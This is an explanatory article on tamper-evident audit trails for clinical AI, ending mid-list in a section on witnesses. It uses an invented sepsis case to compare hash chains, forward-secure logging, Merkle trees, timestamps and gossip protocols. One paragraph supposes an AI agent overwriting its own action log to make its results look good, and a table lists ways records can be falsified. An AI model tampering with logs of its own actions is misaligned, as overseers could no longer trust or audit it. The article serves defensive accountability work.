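# Tamper-evident audit trails for AI systems in medicine and beyond

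## What an audit trail is and why the people keeping it may not be trusted

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions that an organisation keeps so that someone can later reconstruct and judge them. Banks keep audit trails of payments, and hospitals keep them of who opened which patient's file. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the trail covers what the system computed and did, what its users did with the result, and what its developers changed. In a dispute, the party that holds the trail is often under suspicion itself. Cryptographers and engineers have therefore developed trails that an outsider can check without trusting the holder.

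An audit trail is built from a log, which is a stored sequence of entries that each usually include a time, an actor and an event. Many logs are not audit trails. A server may log ten thousand restarts a day, for example, but nobody could use those entries to work out why a patient went untreated. The log-keeper is the party that stores the log and so could alter it. In medicine, that is usually a software vendor or a hospital.

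Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through the records to the events and people behind it. Accountability requires more. On her blog, Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, describes responsibility as something a society assigns to individuals for their actions, and accountability as the capacity to assign it to the correct agency. A record can therefore provide traceability without accountability if it leads to a named engineer whom no employer, regulator or court will ever question. *Humanizing AI in medical training* defines accountability more technically, as the ability to identify a misbehaving system or subsystem, collect evidence of the misbehaviour, and judge the output against the medical standard of care.

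A log is tamper-evident if a later change to it leaves a trace that a checker can find, and tamper-proof if nobody can change it at all. The seal on a medicine bottle is tamper-evident. Anyone can break it, but the next person to pick up the bottle can see that somebody did. Engineers can make a log tamper-evident with digital signatures and hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. They can't make it tamper-proof on ordinary computers, because whoever controls the machine can overwrite or wipe the disk. Tamper-evidence only helps if somebody checks the log, and it doesn't show whether an entry was correct when it was recorded, just as an intact seal doesn't show whether the factory put the right pills in the bottle.

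### The sepsis case

The following case is invented. A hospital uses a vendor's AI model to watch for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. The model gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and the software alerts staff when a score reaches a set threshold. The vendor raises that threshold from 0.30 to 0.40. Nine days later, at 02:14, a patient scores 0.31 and the software does not alert staff. At 02:20 a doctor has the score on screen for four seconds. At 06:00 the patient collapses.

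Under the old threshold, an alert would have fired at 02:14, three hours and 46 minutes before the collapse. These facts alone don't establish that the alert would have saved the patient, or that the vendor was wrong to make the change. A low threshold produces many false alarms, and staff who hear them all night stop paying attention to alarms. An investigator would want to know who chose 0.40 and on what evidence, whether the vendor told the hospital, and what the doctor took in during those four seconds.

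Any answers would be in two logs. The vendor keeps a log of its software releases, which should record the threshold change with its date, author and reason. The hospital keeps the log of scores, alerts and screen views, but an alert that did not fire leaves no entry unless somebody designed the software to write one.

### Bryson's argument for records

Bryson holds that societies can govern AI much as they govern banks and ministries, by keeping accounts of who did what and making people answer for it. In *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson and Theodorou (2019) argue that every aspect of an artefact follows from design decisions. They acknowledge that it is not trivial to know what an AI system is doing, but claim that its makers can keep records good enough to show what went wrong, and how and why they came to build a system that could fail that way.

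*The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bryson, 2019) argues that automating part of a system's design does not stop it being design. This applies to machine learning, where a training process sets the model's internal numbers instead of a programmer. People still choose the learning algorithm and the training data. They decide when the model is good enough to release, which test to judge that by, and whether to go on testing if the system continues to learn in use. They can document each of these choices. The sepsis threshold is a simple example because it sits outside the learned part of the model. The vendor picked 0.40 and could have recorded who picked it and why.

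The ability to record a decision does not guarantee that anyone will record it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) point out in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that digital systems do not inherently produce the records that accountability needs, and that anyone can easily design a system that destroys its records. Whether a system keeps a log is a design decision, so a buyer can ask for one and a legislator can require it.

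In *AI & Global Governance*, a short essay for the United Nations University, Bryson (2018) says that organisations developing software should log what code they write, who writes it, when and why. They should also log the software and data libraries they use and the hardware on which they develop the system. They should document their tests before release, and keep monitoring and maintaining the code while people use it.

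Bryson's chapter with Theodorou adds practical detail, most of it ordinary software practice. A revision control system, which stores successive versions of code, records exactly who made each change and when, provided each developer has their own login. It records the reason only if the developer enters one. Bryson and Theodorou concede that not every team does these things, and they call the general disregard for the origins of software and data libraries scandalous. Companies already keep records of access permissions, along with financial accounts and meeting minutes, to show that people worked properly together. Inside an AI system, permissions can also limit each part to the information it is likely to need, which makes the system safer and cheaper to run.

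The audit trail also includes a log of what the system perceived and did in operation. For the sepsis model, this would record the patient data that went in at 02:14, the score of 0.31, the threshold in force and the fact that no alert was sent. Bryson and Theodorou give the example of driverless cars. They write that within a week of every death involving one, newspapers had shown what the car perceived, how it had categorised this, and what it was doing at the time. Bryson first published that claim in November 2018, so it covers only the crashes up to then. The example also comes from an unusually favourable industry. Bryson and Theodorou credit the car makers' logging to heavy regulation, which was introduced because cars kill so many people, and they want the same enforcement for other AI in socially critical roles.

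Developers should be liable for the damage their software does unless they can prove due diligence, meaning that they took reasonable care. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer from the injured person, who usually has to show that the developer was careless. Developers would find it hard to prove due diligence without records. In her essay, Bryson gives most of the enforcement to local prosecutors, working alongside specialist regulators, with coordination between countries because the companies operate across borders. In her 2019 chapter on law, she goes further and suggests that the law could treat a failure to provide for accountability as negligence in itself.

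Bryson and Theodorou judge whether a company has taken enough care by the demonstrated standards of the community, so a company is liable for damage when it falls below good practice in its sector. This test is weaker where the whole sector has poor habits, and they say the sector's habits with software and data libraries are poor. They would still hold companies liable for obviously bad conduct. According to the chapter on law, "some combination of expertise and precedent" determines what counts as adequate, but that may not exist yet for a hospital's AI supplier.

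In an interview that accompanies InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency*, Bryson argues that organisations should carry the liability, not individual programmers in the way licensed doctors do. A programmer who sees a problem may have a moral duty to speak up, but the company that developed the software owes the damages. A company that builds another firm's AI into its product needs a contract that lets it recover damages from that firm. Bryson also rejects making the AI system itself liable. Law works by threatening people with losses they dread, such as prison, poverty or disgrace, but a developer can add or remove a program's apparent aversion to such things at will. If courts treated AI systems as legal persons, owners could use them like shell companies, which hold the liability while the people who made the decisions keep the money.

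Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost because people wrongly attribute it to a machine. They also warn of the opposite failure, which the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system they could not control. Responsibility should go only to people who have both room to decide and something to lose. The doctor at 02:20 had a good deal to lose, but how much room the doctor had to decide depends on what the screen showed and what, if anything, the hospital's staff had been told about the new threshold. The audit trail should record both.

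### How much an outsider needs to understand

Bryson argues that people can be held accountable for an AI system without understanding how it works internally. Many engineers object that modern AI is too complex for this, because no one can follow how a large neural network reaches its output. In her chapter on law, Bryson points out that auditors examining a company look for audit trails, or perhaps witnesses, that show whether people followed the proper procedures, and do not need to explain the synapses of its employees. She defines transparency as the property of a system that makes it possible to trace accountability and allocate responsibility, so a system is transparent enough once people can do both. "The goal of transparency is never complete comprehension," she and Theodorou write. Publishing all the source code can even hinder accountability, by giving people more material than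 they can absorb while leaving it unclear who was responsible.

The two authors support this with experiments. In a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, people had to decide whether to rely on a pattern-recognition program. Seeing only a percentage for its accuracy on each image was enough for them to adjust how far they trusted it. In work at Bath, many people who watched a mobile robot credited it with abilities it did not have. Those who also saw a live display of the priorities the robot was acting on understood it more accurately, though they also rated it as more intelligent. These results show that a little well-chosen information corrects people's beliefs about a machine. They are weaker support for the claim about accountability, since nobody in these studies had to decide who was to blame for an injury.

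Process audits put this idea into practice. Bryson (2025), in *AI, Corporate Responsibility, and Democratic Legitimacy*, a keynote at the GOTO Copenhagen software conference, begins by observing that human institutions far more complex than AI work adequately even though no single person fully understands them. According to InfoQ's report of the talk, she said that the European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act both provide for audits. Auditors under both laws, she said, will ask whether the company followed best practice, what tests it ran, and how it knew that a product was ready for release, but they will not examine what each neuron in a network does. She summed up the AI Act as a demand for "decent DevOps", where DevOps is the discipline of building and running software as one continuous, documented process.

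An auditor could put those same three questions to the sepsis vendor about the change to 0.40. If the vendor had tested the new threshold on past patients, there should be a result, and if it had approved the release, there should be an approval with a name on it. The auditor would not need to explain why the model gave this patient 0.31 and not 0.41. That is a strength of the approach, but a vendor with exemplary paperwork might still have a model that scores septic patients too low. Bryson does not rely on paperwork alone, and notes that testers can examine even the most obscure system without looking inside it, by varying the inputs and seeing how the outputs change.

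In the 2018 essay, Bryson describes trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. People don't have that relationship with software, and they shouldn't need to, because its makers can build it so that others can find out how well it performs its task and who is responsible for it. On her blog, she defines trust as an expectation of good behaviour from someone who is free to behave otherwise and whose behaviour the truster doesn't actually know. Transparency may leave people with a feeling of trust, but it removes the need for blind trust by letting them know what that behaviour is.

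### The medical application

Bryson's examples come from cars, company accounts and government offices. No work by her or her co-authors on clinicians' records has come to light. Among the journal articles in her curriculum vitae (Bryson, 2025), the closest to medicine is one with Elise Racine on epidemic modelling and health education. *Posts in 2026* (Bryson, 2026) lists a chapter on human control of AI in defence and the one with Schmitz on public administration. Other authors have applied the idea to medicine.

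*Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a review of the clinical evidence, divides responsibility much as her scheme does. Developers are responsible for design, testing, documentation, cybersecurity and control of updates. Institutions are responsible for what they buy, checking that it works on their own patients, monitoring and training. Clinicians are responsible for using the tool within its intended purpose and applying their own judgement. The review says hospitals should settle this division before they deploy a system, and that software should record each case where clinician and AI disagree so that others can review the quality of care. Under this division, the vendor is responsible for the threshold change and the hospital is responsible for monitoring its effects.

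*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, a system that records, as part of care, the evidence available at each stage of a case and the probability it assigns to each option. It can choose only from a fixed set of actions. A clinician reads the record before approving, modifying or rejecting the proposed order. If the diagnosis turns out to have been wrong, a reviewer can go through the case step by step, as doctors do at a morbidity and mortality conference, where hospital staff discuss deaths and complications. The evaluation used only past cases. It is still unknown whether working clinicians would read such a record or whether it would change what they order.

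### Who might falsify the record, and how

All of this assumes that the record is true. On Bryson's formal definition, trust is involved when one party does not know how another behaves and the other is free to behave badly. An investigator can learn from a log on the vendor's server how the sepsis model behaved, but not how the vendor handled the log. Since the vendor was free to handle it however it liked, the investigator still has to trust the vendor to have kept the log honestly.

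Bryson's texts address part of this problem. Her chapter on law observes that digital technology makes it easy to obscure or delete records, and that institutions choose how, where and for how long they store their logs. She and Schmitz add that nothing guarantees that a system will store its records "immutably", the closest she comes to the language of tamper-evidence. She calls for logging, cybersecurity and enforcement, but does not specify the cryptography that would let an outsider detect a changed entry.

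Her liability rule makes the gap matter more. If a vendor can escape liability by producing records of its own care, it is writing the evidence for its own defence. It could gain a great deal by inventing or backdating records, but little by deleting them, since a vendor without records has no defence. If the patient has to prove carelessness instead, losing records helps whoever kept them.

Vendors have the clearest opportunity to alter the release log, because they usually run the servers that hold it. They also have a motive. *From Algorithm to Bedside* observes that the clinician on the ward carries legal exposure that the manufacturer often disclaims, and a log showing that the hospital had approved the new threshold would help the manufacturer keep disclaiming it. If the vendor did send a notice and nobody at the hospital acted on it, the hospital would be better off if the log showed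 no notice. Both may also benefit from a record that puts all the responsibility on the doctor.

*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) asked clinicians what the AI community was overlooking about AI agents that prescribe. Their overriding concern was that liability for the machine's mistakes would fall on them by default. Some also feared that companies, drug makers or politicians would shape the platform to push particular treatments. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British interview study, a doctor pointed out that the doctor signs the orders, and asked of wrong AI advice "how much of that blame falls on the developers?" None of these clinicians proposed to falsify anything, but fear of unfair blame is a motive to do so, and a doctor who cannot edit the hospital's screen-view log can still write a late note in the patient's file.

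Individual developers may have a reason of their own, separate from the vendor's, to alter the logs, because they may want to hide a mistake from their employer. Bryson's preference for holding companies liable weakens this motive but does not remove it, since people also lose jobs over mistakes. A shared login makes such mistakes easy to hide. An intruder who breaks into the vendor's or the hospital's network may also alter logs to cover the break-in, extort money or do harm. Bryson includes people who change a system's operation through such attacks among those the law should hold to account.

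The AI system itself can also change the log. A model that only computes a score cannot do this, but an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software, may have permission to write to the same storage that holds the record of its actions. It could damage that record by mistake, or because its training rewarded results that looked good to whoever was checking. The sepsis model is not an agent, but a vendor might well use one to install updates. Bryson and Theodorou advise giving each part of a system only the access it needs. Extended to this case, their advice would keep an agent from overwriting its own log.

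All of these parties have much the same methods open to them, though not the same access.

| Method | What the falsifier does | How it could look in the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| Alter | Changes an existing entry | The 02:14 score becomes 0.29, so that no alert was due under either threshold |
| Delete | Removes an existing entry | The doctor's four-second screen view disappears |
| Omit | Never writes the entry | The vendor changes the threshold through a settings page that leaves no log entry |
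| Backdate | Gives an entry an earlier time than its true one | After the collapse, the vendor writes a notice to the hospital and dates it nine days back |
| Split view | Shows different readers different versions of one log | The regulator sees the change to 0.40, while the hospital's copy still has 0.30 |
| False entry | Writes something untrue at the time of the event | A developer marks the new threshold "tested on past patients" when nobody ran the test |

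Altering or deleting an entry changes the log, so comparing the log with an earlier fingerprint can expose the change. A backdated notice can be detected only if something outside the vendor's control establishes when each entry joined the log. The regulator and the hospital can detect a split view only by comparing what they each received. An omitted entry, or one that was false from the start, leaves no earlier version to compare with, so detecting it requires a second source, such as the hospital's own nightly log of the threshold its software is using.

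## How a log can reveal that an entry was changed

With hashes, a checker needs to keep only a few dozen bytes to compare a log with its earlier state. A second copy of the whole log would also allow the comparison, but it would be large and full of other patients' data.

Suppose the hospital's log for the night of the sepsis case holds eight entries, e0 to e7. Entry e4 records the score of 0.31 at 02:14, e5 records the doctor's four-second screen view at 02:20, and e7 records the collapse at 06:00. The hospital is the log-keeper. The patient's family, the doctor and the vendor all have reasons to check what the hospital later hands over.

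### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, but if someone changes 0.31 to 0.29 in e4, the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. Anyone can compute a hash, because doing so requires no secret. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find a second input that gives the same hash, so an auditor who kept the hash of e4 can compare it with the hash of the e4 that arrives a year later to tell whether the entry is the original.

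A signer computes a digital signature from the data with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A message authentication code, or MAC, serves a similar purpose, but its maker and checker share one secret key. MACs are much faster to compute than signatures. But anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, so a court can't tell from a MAC which of the two parties wrote an entry.

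Signing every entry separately doesn't make a log tamper-evident. If an intruder without the key edits e4, its signature no longer matches, but if the intruder deletes e5, the seven remaining entries still have valid signatures. The hospital holds the key, so it can rewrite any entry and sign it again.

### The hash chain

The simplest repair for the missing e5 is to make each hash depend on the one before it:

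```
h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)
```

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value. The final value, h7, depends on all eight entries and their order. If someone changes the score in e4, h4, h5, h6 and h7 all change. Deleting e5, or inserting an entry between e2 and e3, also changes every later value. An auditor who wrote down h7 at 07:00 can recompute the chain from the entries and check whether it still ends in the same 32 bytes.

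The formula contains no secret, so the hospital can change e4, recompute h4 to h7 in well under a second, and store a new chain in which every link fits. A signature on h7 doesn't prevent this, since the hospital can sign the new h7 too. Only a value that has already left the hospital's control can expose the change, and it protects only the entries recorded before it left. If the auditor last collected a value at 02:00, after e3, the hospital can still rewrite the entries for the score, the screen view and the collapse undetected.

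A chain also remains valid if someone cuts off its end. If only entries e0 to e4 and h0 to h4 are left, the log still passes the check, but it shows no doctor looking at the screen that night.

### Keys that the machine erases

An outside intruder is easier to stop than the hospital itself, because the machine worked properly before the break-in. In *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, first written in 1998, Bellare and Yee (2001) showed how to limit the damage from a stolen secret key. With forward security, a key stolen today cannot be used to forge yesterday's entries. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) built a full logging protocol on the same idea in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*.

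Their protocol uses two machines. One writes the log and may fall to an attacker. The other is trusted, but the first contacts it only now and then. (With a fast, reliable connection, the first machine could simply send every entry across as it happened.) At the start, the two share a secret key, k0. For each entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain, computes a MAC of the new chain value, and replaces the key with its own hash:

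```
t_i     = MAC(k_i, h_i)
k_{i+1} = H(k_i)
```

The logging machine hashes each key k_i to produce the next one, then immediately overwrites k_i. Hash functions can't be run backwards, so k6 can't be used to recover k5 or k4. The trusted machine still has k0, so it can derive every key and check every MAC. A single correct MAC on the latest chain value authenticates all the entries before it.

If an intruder takes over the hospital's machine at 03:00, just after e5, they find k6 in its memory. No method can stop them from writing whatever they like from then on, but they can't alter the 02:14 score, because a new MAC for e4 would need k4. They can also wipe the whole disk. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that only hardware, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout, would prevent this. But the trusted machine has a record that the log exists and will find it missing at the next contact.

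Cutting off the end of the log is harder to detect. An intruder who deletes e5 and everything after it leaves a shorter log whose remaining MACs are all correct. Schneier and Kelsey therefore have the machine write a closing entry before it destroys the last key. The intruder can't forge this entry at an earlier point in the log, so a log without one is suspicious, although a machine that crashed would also leave such a log.

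*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a logger for Linux servers that deals with this truncation attack differently. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stored its authentication tags unencrypted beside the entries, so an intruder could delete the latest entries and put back the old tag that matched the shorter log. Nitro keeps one running tag in memory and only occasionally saves an encrypted copy. The intruder can't recover the older tag, and the current one doesn't match a shortened log. The saved copies also help an auditor find how far the log is still intact, whereas a single tag for the whole file would show only that the file had changed.

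A break-in usually leaves traces in the log, and the intruder most wants to change those entries. Many loggers queue entries and process them a moment later, by which time the intruder may control the queue. To avoid this delay, Nitro computes each MAC inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, as the event happens. Zhao and colleagues assume that Nitro can compute the MAC and replace the key before the intruder gains full control.

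Forward security does not protect against a log-keeper who kept a copy of the first key, k0. Anyone with k0, including the vendor, the hospital, or whoever holds it to check the log, can derive every later key, rewrite any entry, and produce correct MACs for the new version. In a mailing-list post, *Interesting bit of a quote*, Travis H. (2006) quotes Kelsey's own warning that these logs work only if the logging machine is behaving honestly when it writes them. Kelsey also credits Jason Holt with a version that uses digital signatures, so that a checker no longer needs a secret that could be used to forge entries. However, the log-keeper still generates the first signing key and may keep it. In the sepsis case, forward security is a good defence against a criminal who breaks into the hospital's network, but it does not stop a vendor who planned from the start to be able to edit the log.

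### The Merkle tree

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, drop the assumption that the log-keeper was ever honest. The keeper writes and signs the log, and may cheat at any time. After each new entry, the keeper must publish a signed hash that commits it to the whole log so far, and it must prove on demand that its current log agrees with what it published before. A hash chain could support this, but each proof would be huge because a checker has to work through every entry between the one in question and the latest hash. To avoid this, Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree.

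For the eight entries of the sepsis night, the tree looks like this:

```
                        root
                /                  \
            N03                      N47
          /     \                  /     \
       N01       N23            N45       N67
      /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
     L0   L1   L2   L3        L4   L5   L6   L7
```

Each L is the hash of one entry, and each N is the hash of the two values below it, so N03 covers entries e0 to e3. The software puts a 0 in front of an entry before hashing it and a 1 in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass one off as the other. Changing any entry changes the root hash at the top.

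Suppose the doctor wants to prove that the log really contained a view of four seconds. The doctor has the root that the hospital signed at 07:00. The hospital hands over e5 with three hashes: L4, N67 and N03. The doctor's expert then computes:

```
L5   = H(0 || e5)
N45  = H(1 || L4  || L5)
N47  = H(1 || N45 || N67)
root = H(1 || N03 || N47)
```

If the result equals the signed root, e5 was in the log at that position. This is an inclusion proof, and here it takes 96 bytes. The expert never sees another patient's entry. If the hospital had changed four seconds to forty, L5 and every value above it would be different. To make the altered entry fit the old root, the hospital would have to find other data with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly do.

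An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log, so checking that a later version preserves an earlier one requires a consistency proof. Suppose an outside auditor collected a signed root at 02:00, when the log held four entries and its root was N03. At 07:00 the auditor receives the new root for eight entries and asks for proof that the hospital has only added entries. The hospital sends N47, and the auditor computes H(1 || N03 || N47), using the 02:00 root as N03. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged and the other four came after them. If the hospital had altered e2 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different N03, and the hospital could not find a value of N47 that made the auditor's computation produce the new root.

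One hash is enough in this case because four entries exactly fill the left half of the tree. But in Crosby and Wallach's example, where a log grows from three entries to seven, the checker needs five hashes: N01, L2, L3, N45 and L6. The checker rebuilds the old root from the first two, with a placeholder for the empty positions, and the new root from all five.

Doubling the size of a log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, a proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned proofs of about 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain would have needed about 800 megabytes. Their proofs were larger than this calculation would give, partly because each one included a second path to the newest entry and 20 bytes of searchable labels with each hash.

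Those labels let an auditor check that a list of search results is complete. Software could flag every threshold change when it writes the entry. Each node then carries the flag if anything beneath it does, and the hashes also cover the flags. When an auditor asks for all threshold changes, the keeper returns them along with the parts of the tree it skipped, and the auditor checks that none of the skipped parts has a flag. A vendor could not leave the change to 0.40 off the list without the auditor noticing. But somebody has to choose the labels before the log begins, and an entry that was never flagged will not appear in the results.

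The tree also makes backdating harder. If the vendor keeps its release log as a tree, it can add its backdated notice to the hospital only at the end, after entries with later dates. If the hospital saved a root between the claimed date and the collapse, it can ask the vendor to prove that the notice was in that version of the log, and the vendor will be unable to do so.

All these checks work only if someone outside has collected a root at the right time. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the keeper knows nobody will ever check a particular root, it can safely tamper with the entries that only that root covers. They assume at least one honest auditor, and they want people who submit entries to pass the signed roots to auditors immediately. Even then, a tree cannot show that the keeper never wrote an entry, and a keeper with two separate trees can give different readers correct proofs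 from different trees.

### How fast these logs run

Cryptography takes computing time, which can make a logger lose entries when the machine is overloaded. Zhao and colleagues ran heavy workloads on a server with 36 processor cores and measured how much log data each system lost. QuickLog2, the best earlier tamper-evident logger they could find, lost between 31% and 98%, depending on the task. eAudit, which has no cryptographic protection, lost at most 5%. When the researchers simply added MACs to eAudit, its losses rose to between 10% and 52%. Nitro never lost more than 2.2%.

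These were stress tests run by Nitro's own designers, but the difference has plausible explanations. Nitro gives each processor core its own key, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. It also writes compact entries, which averaged 24 bytes in one test, against 850 for the standard Linux logger. Losing entries also makes a log less useful as evidence. If an entry disappears after the machine has added it to the running tag, the log will fail its check even though nobody tampered with it. If the entry disappears before then, the log will pass with no sign that the entry existed.

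Clinical AI produces far less data than this. A hospital that scored 1,000 patients every 15 minutes would log about one score per second. Crosby and Wallach's thirteen departmental servers averaged ten events a second in total, and their prototype could handle 1,750 a second on a desktop processor of the time. Signatures took up more than four-fifths of its processing time. The researchers estimated that signing one root for every 16 entries would raise the rate to about 17,000 a second. This is safe because a signed root also covers the entries before it.

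*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a more recent prototype that records decisions made by an AI system's guard rules. Beshane rebuilt it after an earlier version failed to reproduce its published performance. An operating system normally holds new data in memory before writing it to disk, and a crash before the write destroys the data. Beshane's main finding is that the logger becomes more than a hundred times slower if it waits until the data is on disk before letting the AI system proceed.

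| System | Operation | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Crosby and Wallach | Add an entry and sign the new root | 1,750 per second |
| Crosby and Wallach | The same, with other processors doing the signing | 10,500 per second |
| Crosby and Wallach | Produce an inclusion proof for a recent entry | 8,600 per second |
| Crosby and Wallach | Produce one for any of 80 million entries, from disk | 32 per second |
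| Beshane | Write and sign a record without waiting for the disk | 27,193 per second |
| Beshane | Write and sign a record, waiting for the disk | about 240 per second |
| Beshane | Build and sign a Merkle tree of 100,000 records | 97 milliseconds |
| Beshane | Check one inclusion proof | 4 microseconds |

Waiting for the disk added about 16 milliseconds to a typical request with four active workers and 32 with eight, because they had to wait for the same lock. No clinician would notice either delay in a sepsis score. Beshane tested a single text-matching rule on one computer, so the figures exclude delays from networks and the AI model itself. At these volumes, speed is a poor reason for a hospital system to lack a tamper-evident log. The log still depends on an honest signer, because someone who controls Beshane's signing key can leave out records that are not yet in a signed tree.

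### Keeping signatures checkable for decades

Signatures on a medical log may have to remain secure for decades, whereas a signature that protects a web connection only has to last as long as the connection. A hospital may have to keep a newborn's record until well into that person's adult life, and a lawsuit can run for years after that. In the meantime, signing keys expire or leak, and researchers find weaknesses in once-trusted algorithms.

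Such a weakness affects old records as well as new ones. Someone who obtains the hospital's signing key in 2040 can invent a root, sign it, and date it to the night of the collapse in 2026. The genuine signature is still there, but a judge can no longer tell it from the forgery. The usual protection is a timestamp from an independent service, which signs the root together with the current time. A forger would then need the service's key too. Crosby and Wallach mention a version that needs no key, in which the log-keeper regularly publishes its latest root in a newspaper.

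A timestamp is itself a signature, and its algorithm will eventually become unsafe, so the log-keeper has to renew it. Before then, the keeper obtains a new timestamp, made with a stronger algorithm, that covers both the root and the old timestamp. An expert in 2040 can then work backwards to 2026, because each timestamp shows that the one before it already existed when nobody could yet forge it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards, published a format for such chains of evidence in 2007. The keeper must also save the certificates that show who held the signing keys, because the organisations that issued them may no longer exist by then.

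Renewal takes more work when the hash function itself is weakening. A new timestamp on the old root is not enough, because someone may be able to change the entries beneath the root without changing the root. The keeper must rehash the original entries with a stronger function and timestamp the result. It cannot do this for entries it no longer has, such as those deleted for privacy reasons.

Hash functions can fail within the lifetime of a medical record. Crosby and Wallach's prototype used SHA-1, which Schneier and Kelsey had also suggested. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. They had to construct both files together, so the attack did not let anyone alter an existing record at will. But a dishonest log-keeper often writes the entries itself. A vendor could prepare two versions of a test report with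 the same hash, log the one that suited it at the time, and later present the other in court.

Log designers avoid tying a log to a single hash or signature algorithm. Each hash and signature should carry a label naming its algorithm, so that the keeper can switch to a new one and checkers can still process the old entries. During a changeover, the keeper can sign each root with both the old and the new algorithm, so that a forger would have to break both.

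The next changeover to new signature schemes is under way because a sufficiently large quantum computer could break the most widely used signatures, including the Ed25519 signatures in Beshane's prototype. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first signature standards designed to resist such machines. One of them, ML-DSA, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, against 64 for Ed25519. Another, SLH-DSA, produces signatures of at least 7,856 bytes, but its security rests only on hash functions, which a tamper-evident log depends on anyway. These sizes would be a burden if the software signed every entry. With a Merkle tree it can sign just the root, and one SLH-DSA signature a minute would add about 11 megabytes a day.

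The changeover became more urgent on 5 December 2026, for a reason other than quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the findings are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They have reported the weaknesses to the US government and support its call for a faster move to those standards. Both now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner.

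A hospital or vendor can't tell from this whether the algorithms in its own log are among those affected. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and, as Anthropic and OpenAI put it, "have always existed", so new software would not repair affected signatures already in an archive. The cautious course is to sign new roots with a post-quantum standard and obtain post-quantum timestamps for the old ones. If the log used an outdated hash function, its operator would first rehash the original entries with a current one. A timestamp obtained in January 2027 would establish that a root from the sepsis night existed by then, which protects it against later forgery, but it could not rule out that someone had replaced the root earlier.

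## How outsiders can detect missing entries and conflicting copies

A Merkle tree commits a log-keeper to one version of its log only if every reader has the same root. Otherwise, the sepsis vendor could show the regulator a tree that includes the change to 0.40 and show the hospital a tree that omits it. The vendor could also create the entire log after the collapse, with invented dates, and every hash would be valid. If the vendor had never logged the change, all the proofs would still pass.

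The remedies all depend on something the log-keeper does not control, such as another reader's copy of the root or a receipt held by a patient.

### Two readers with different histories

Li, Krohn and colleagues studied this problem in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (2004) for files on a server that its users do not trust. They had in mind a 2003 attack on Debian, a free operating system, in which an intruder took control of the main servers and the administrators froze development for several days while they looked for damage.

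In the simplest version of SUNDR, each user who reads or writes a file signs the complete history of operations up to that point. Before adding anything, the user's software checks that its own last operation is still in the history. The vendor's release log could work the same way, with the hospital and the regulator as users. If the vendor hides the threshold change from the hospital but not from the regulator, the two sign different histories. From then on, the vendor can't show either of them anything the other signs without being detected, because the new signature would cover a history that doesn't match the reader's own. Li and colleagues call this guarantee fork consistency and proved that their protocol provides it as long as the signatures and hashes are sound.

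One attack remains undetectable. If the regulator writes an entry and then goes offline, the vendor can drop the entry, and the hospital won't notice because it had no reason to expect one. Li and colleagues suggest adding a "time stamp box", a machine that updates a single file every five seconds. Users who all see its latest update know that any fork between them is at most five seconds old. A regulator could similarly add a signed entry to each vendor's log every hour, and a hospital that stopped seeing those entries would know something was wrong.

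Readers can also compare roots directly, a practice engineers call gossip. Suppose the hospital and the regulator each hold a root that the vendor signed for a log of the same length. If the roots differ, the two signatures together prove that the vendor cheated, and anyone can check them, as *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) explains. If the logs differ in length, the readers ask the vendor for a consistency proof. Failure to reply doesn't prove that the vendor cheated, because its server may be down, so the protocol has the other participants repeat the check to make the evidence as strong as possible.

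It is hard to get readers to compare roots. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) instead has routers and other network equipment compare the roots that pass through them. The log-keeper can't tell which readers this equipment covers, so it can't safely give any of them a different root. *Fortress* (2026) relies on connections that people already have, such as the contact lists in a messaging service. Hospitals that bought the same sepsis model could likewise email each other their roots, which are short.

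### Witnesses

*Think Global, Act Local* (2020) argues that direct communication between readers is hard to build and does not scale. It gives the comparison to witnesses, independent parties that countersign a log's roots. In current designs the procedure has four steps:

1. The log-keeper sends the witness a new root, with a consistency proof from the last root that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof against its stored copy of the earlier root.
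3. If the proof is correct, the witness signs the new root together with the current time, and stores it in place of the old one.
4. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

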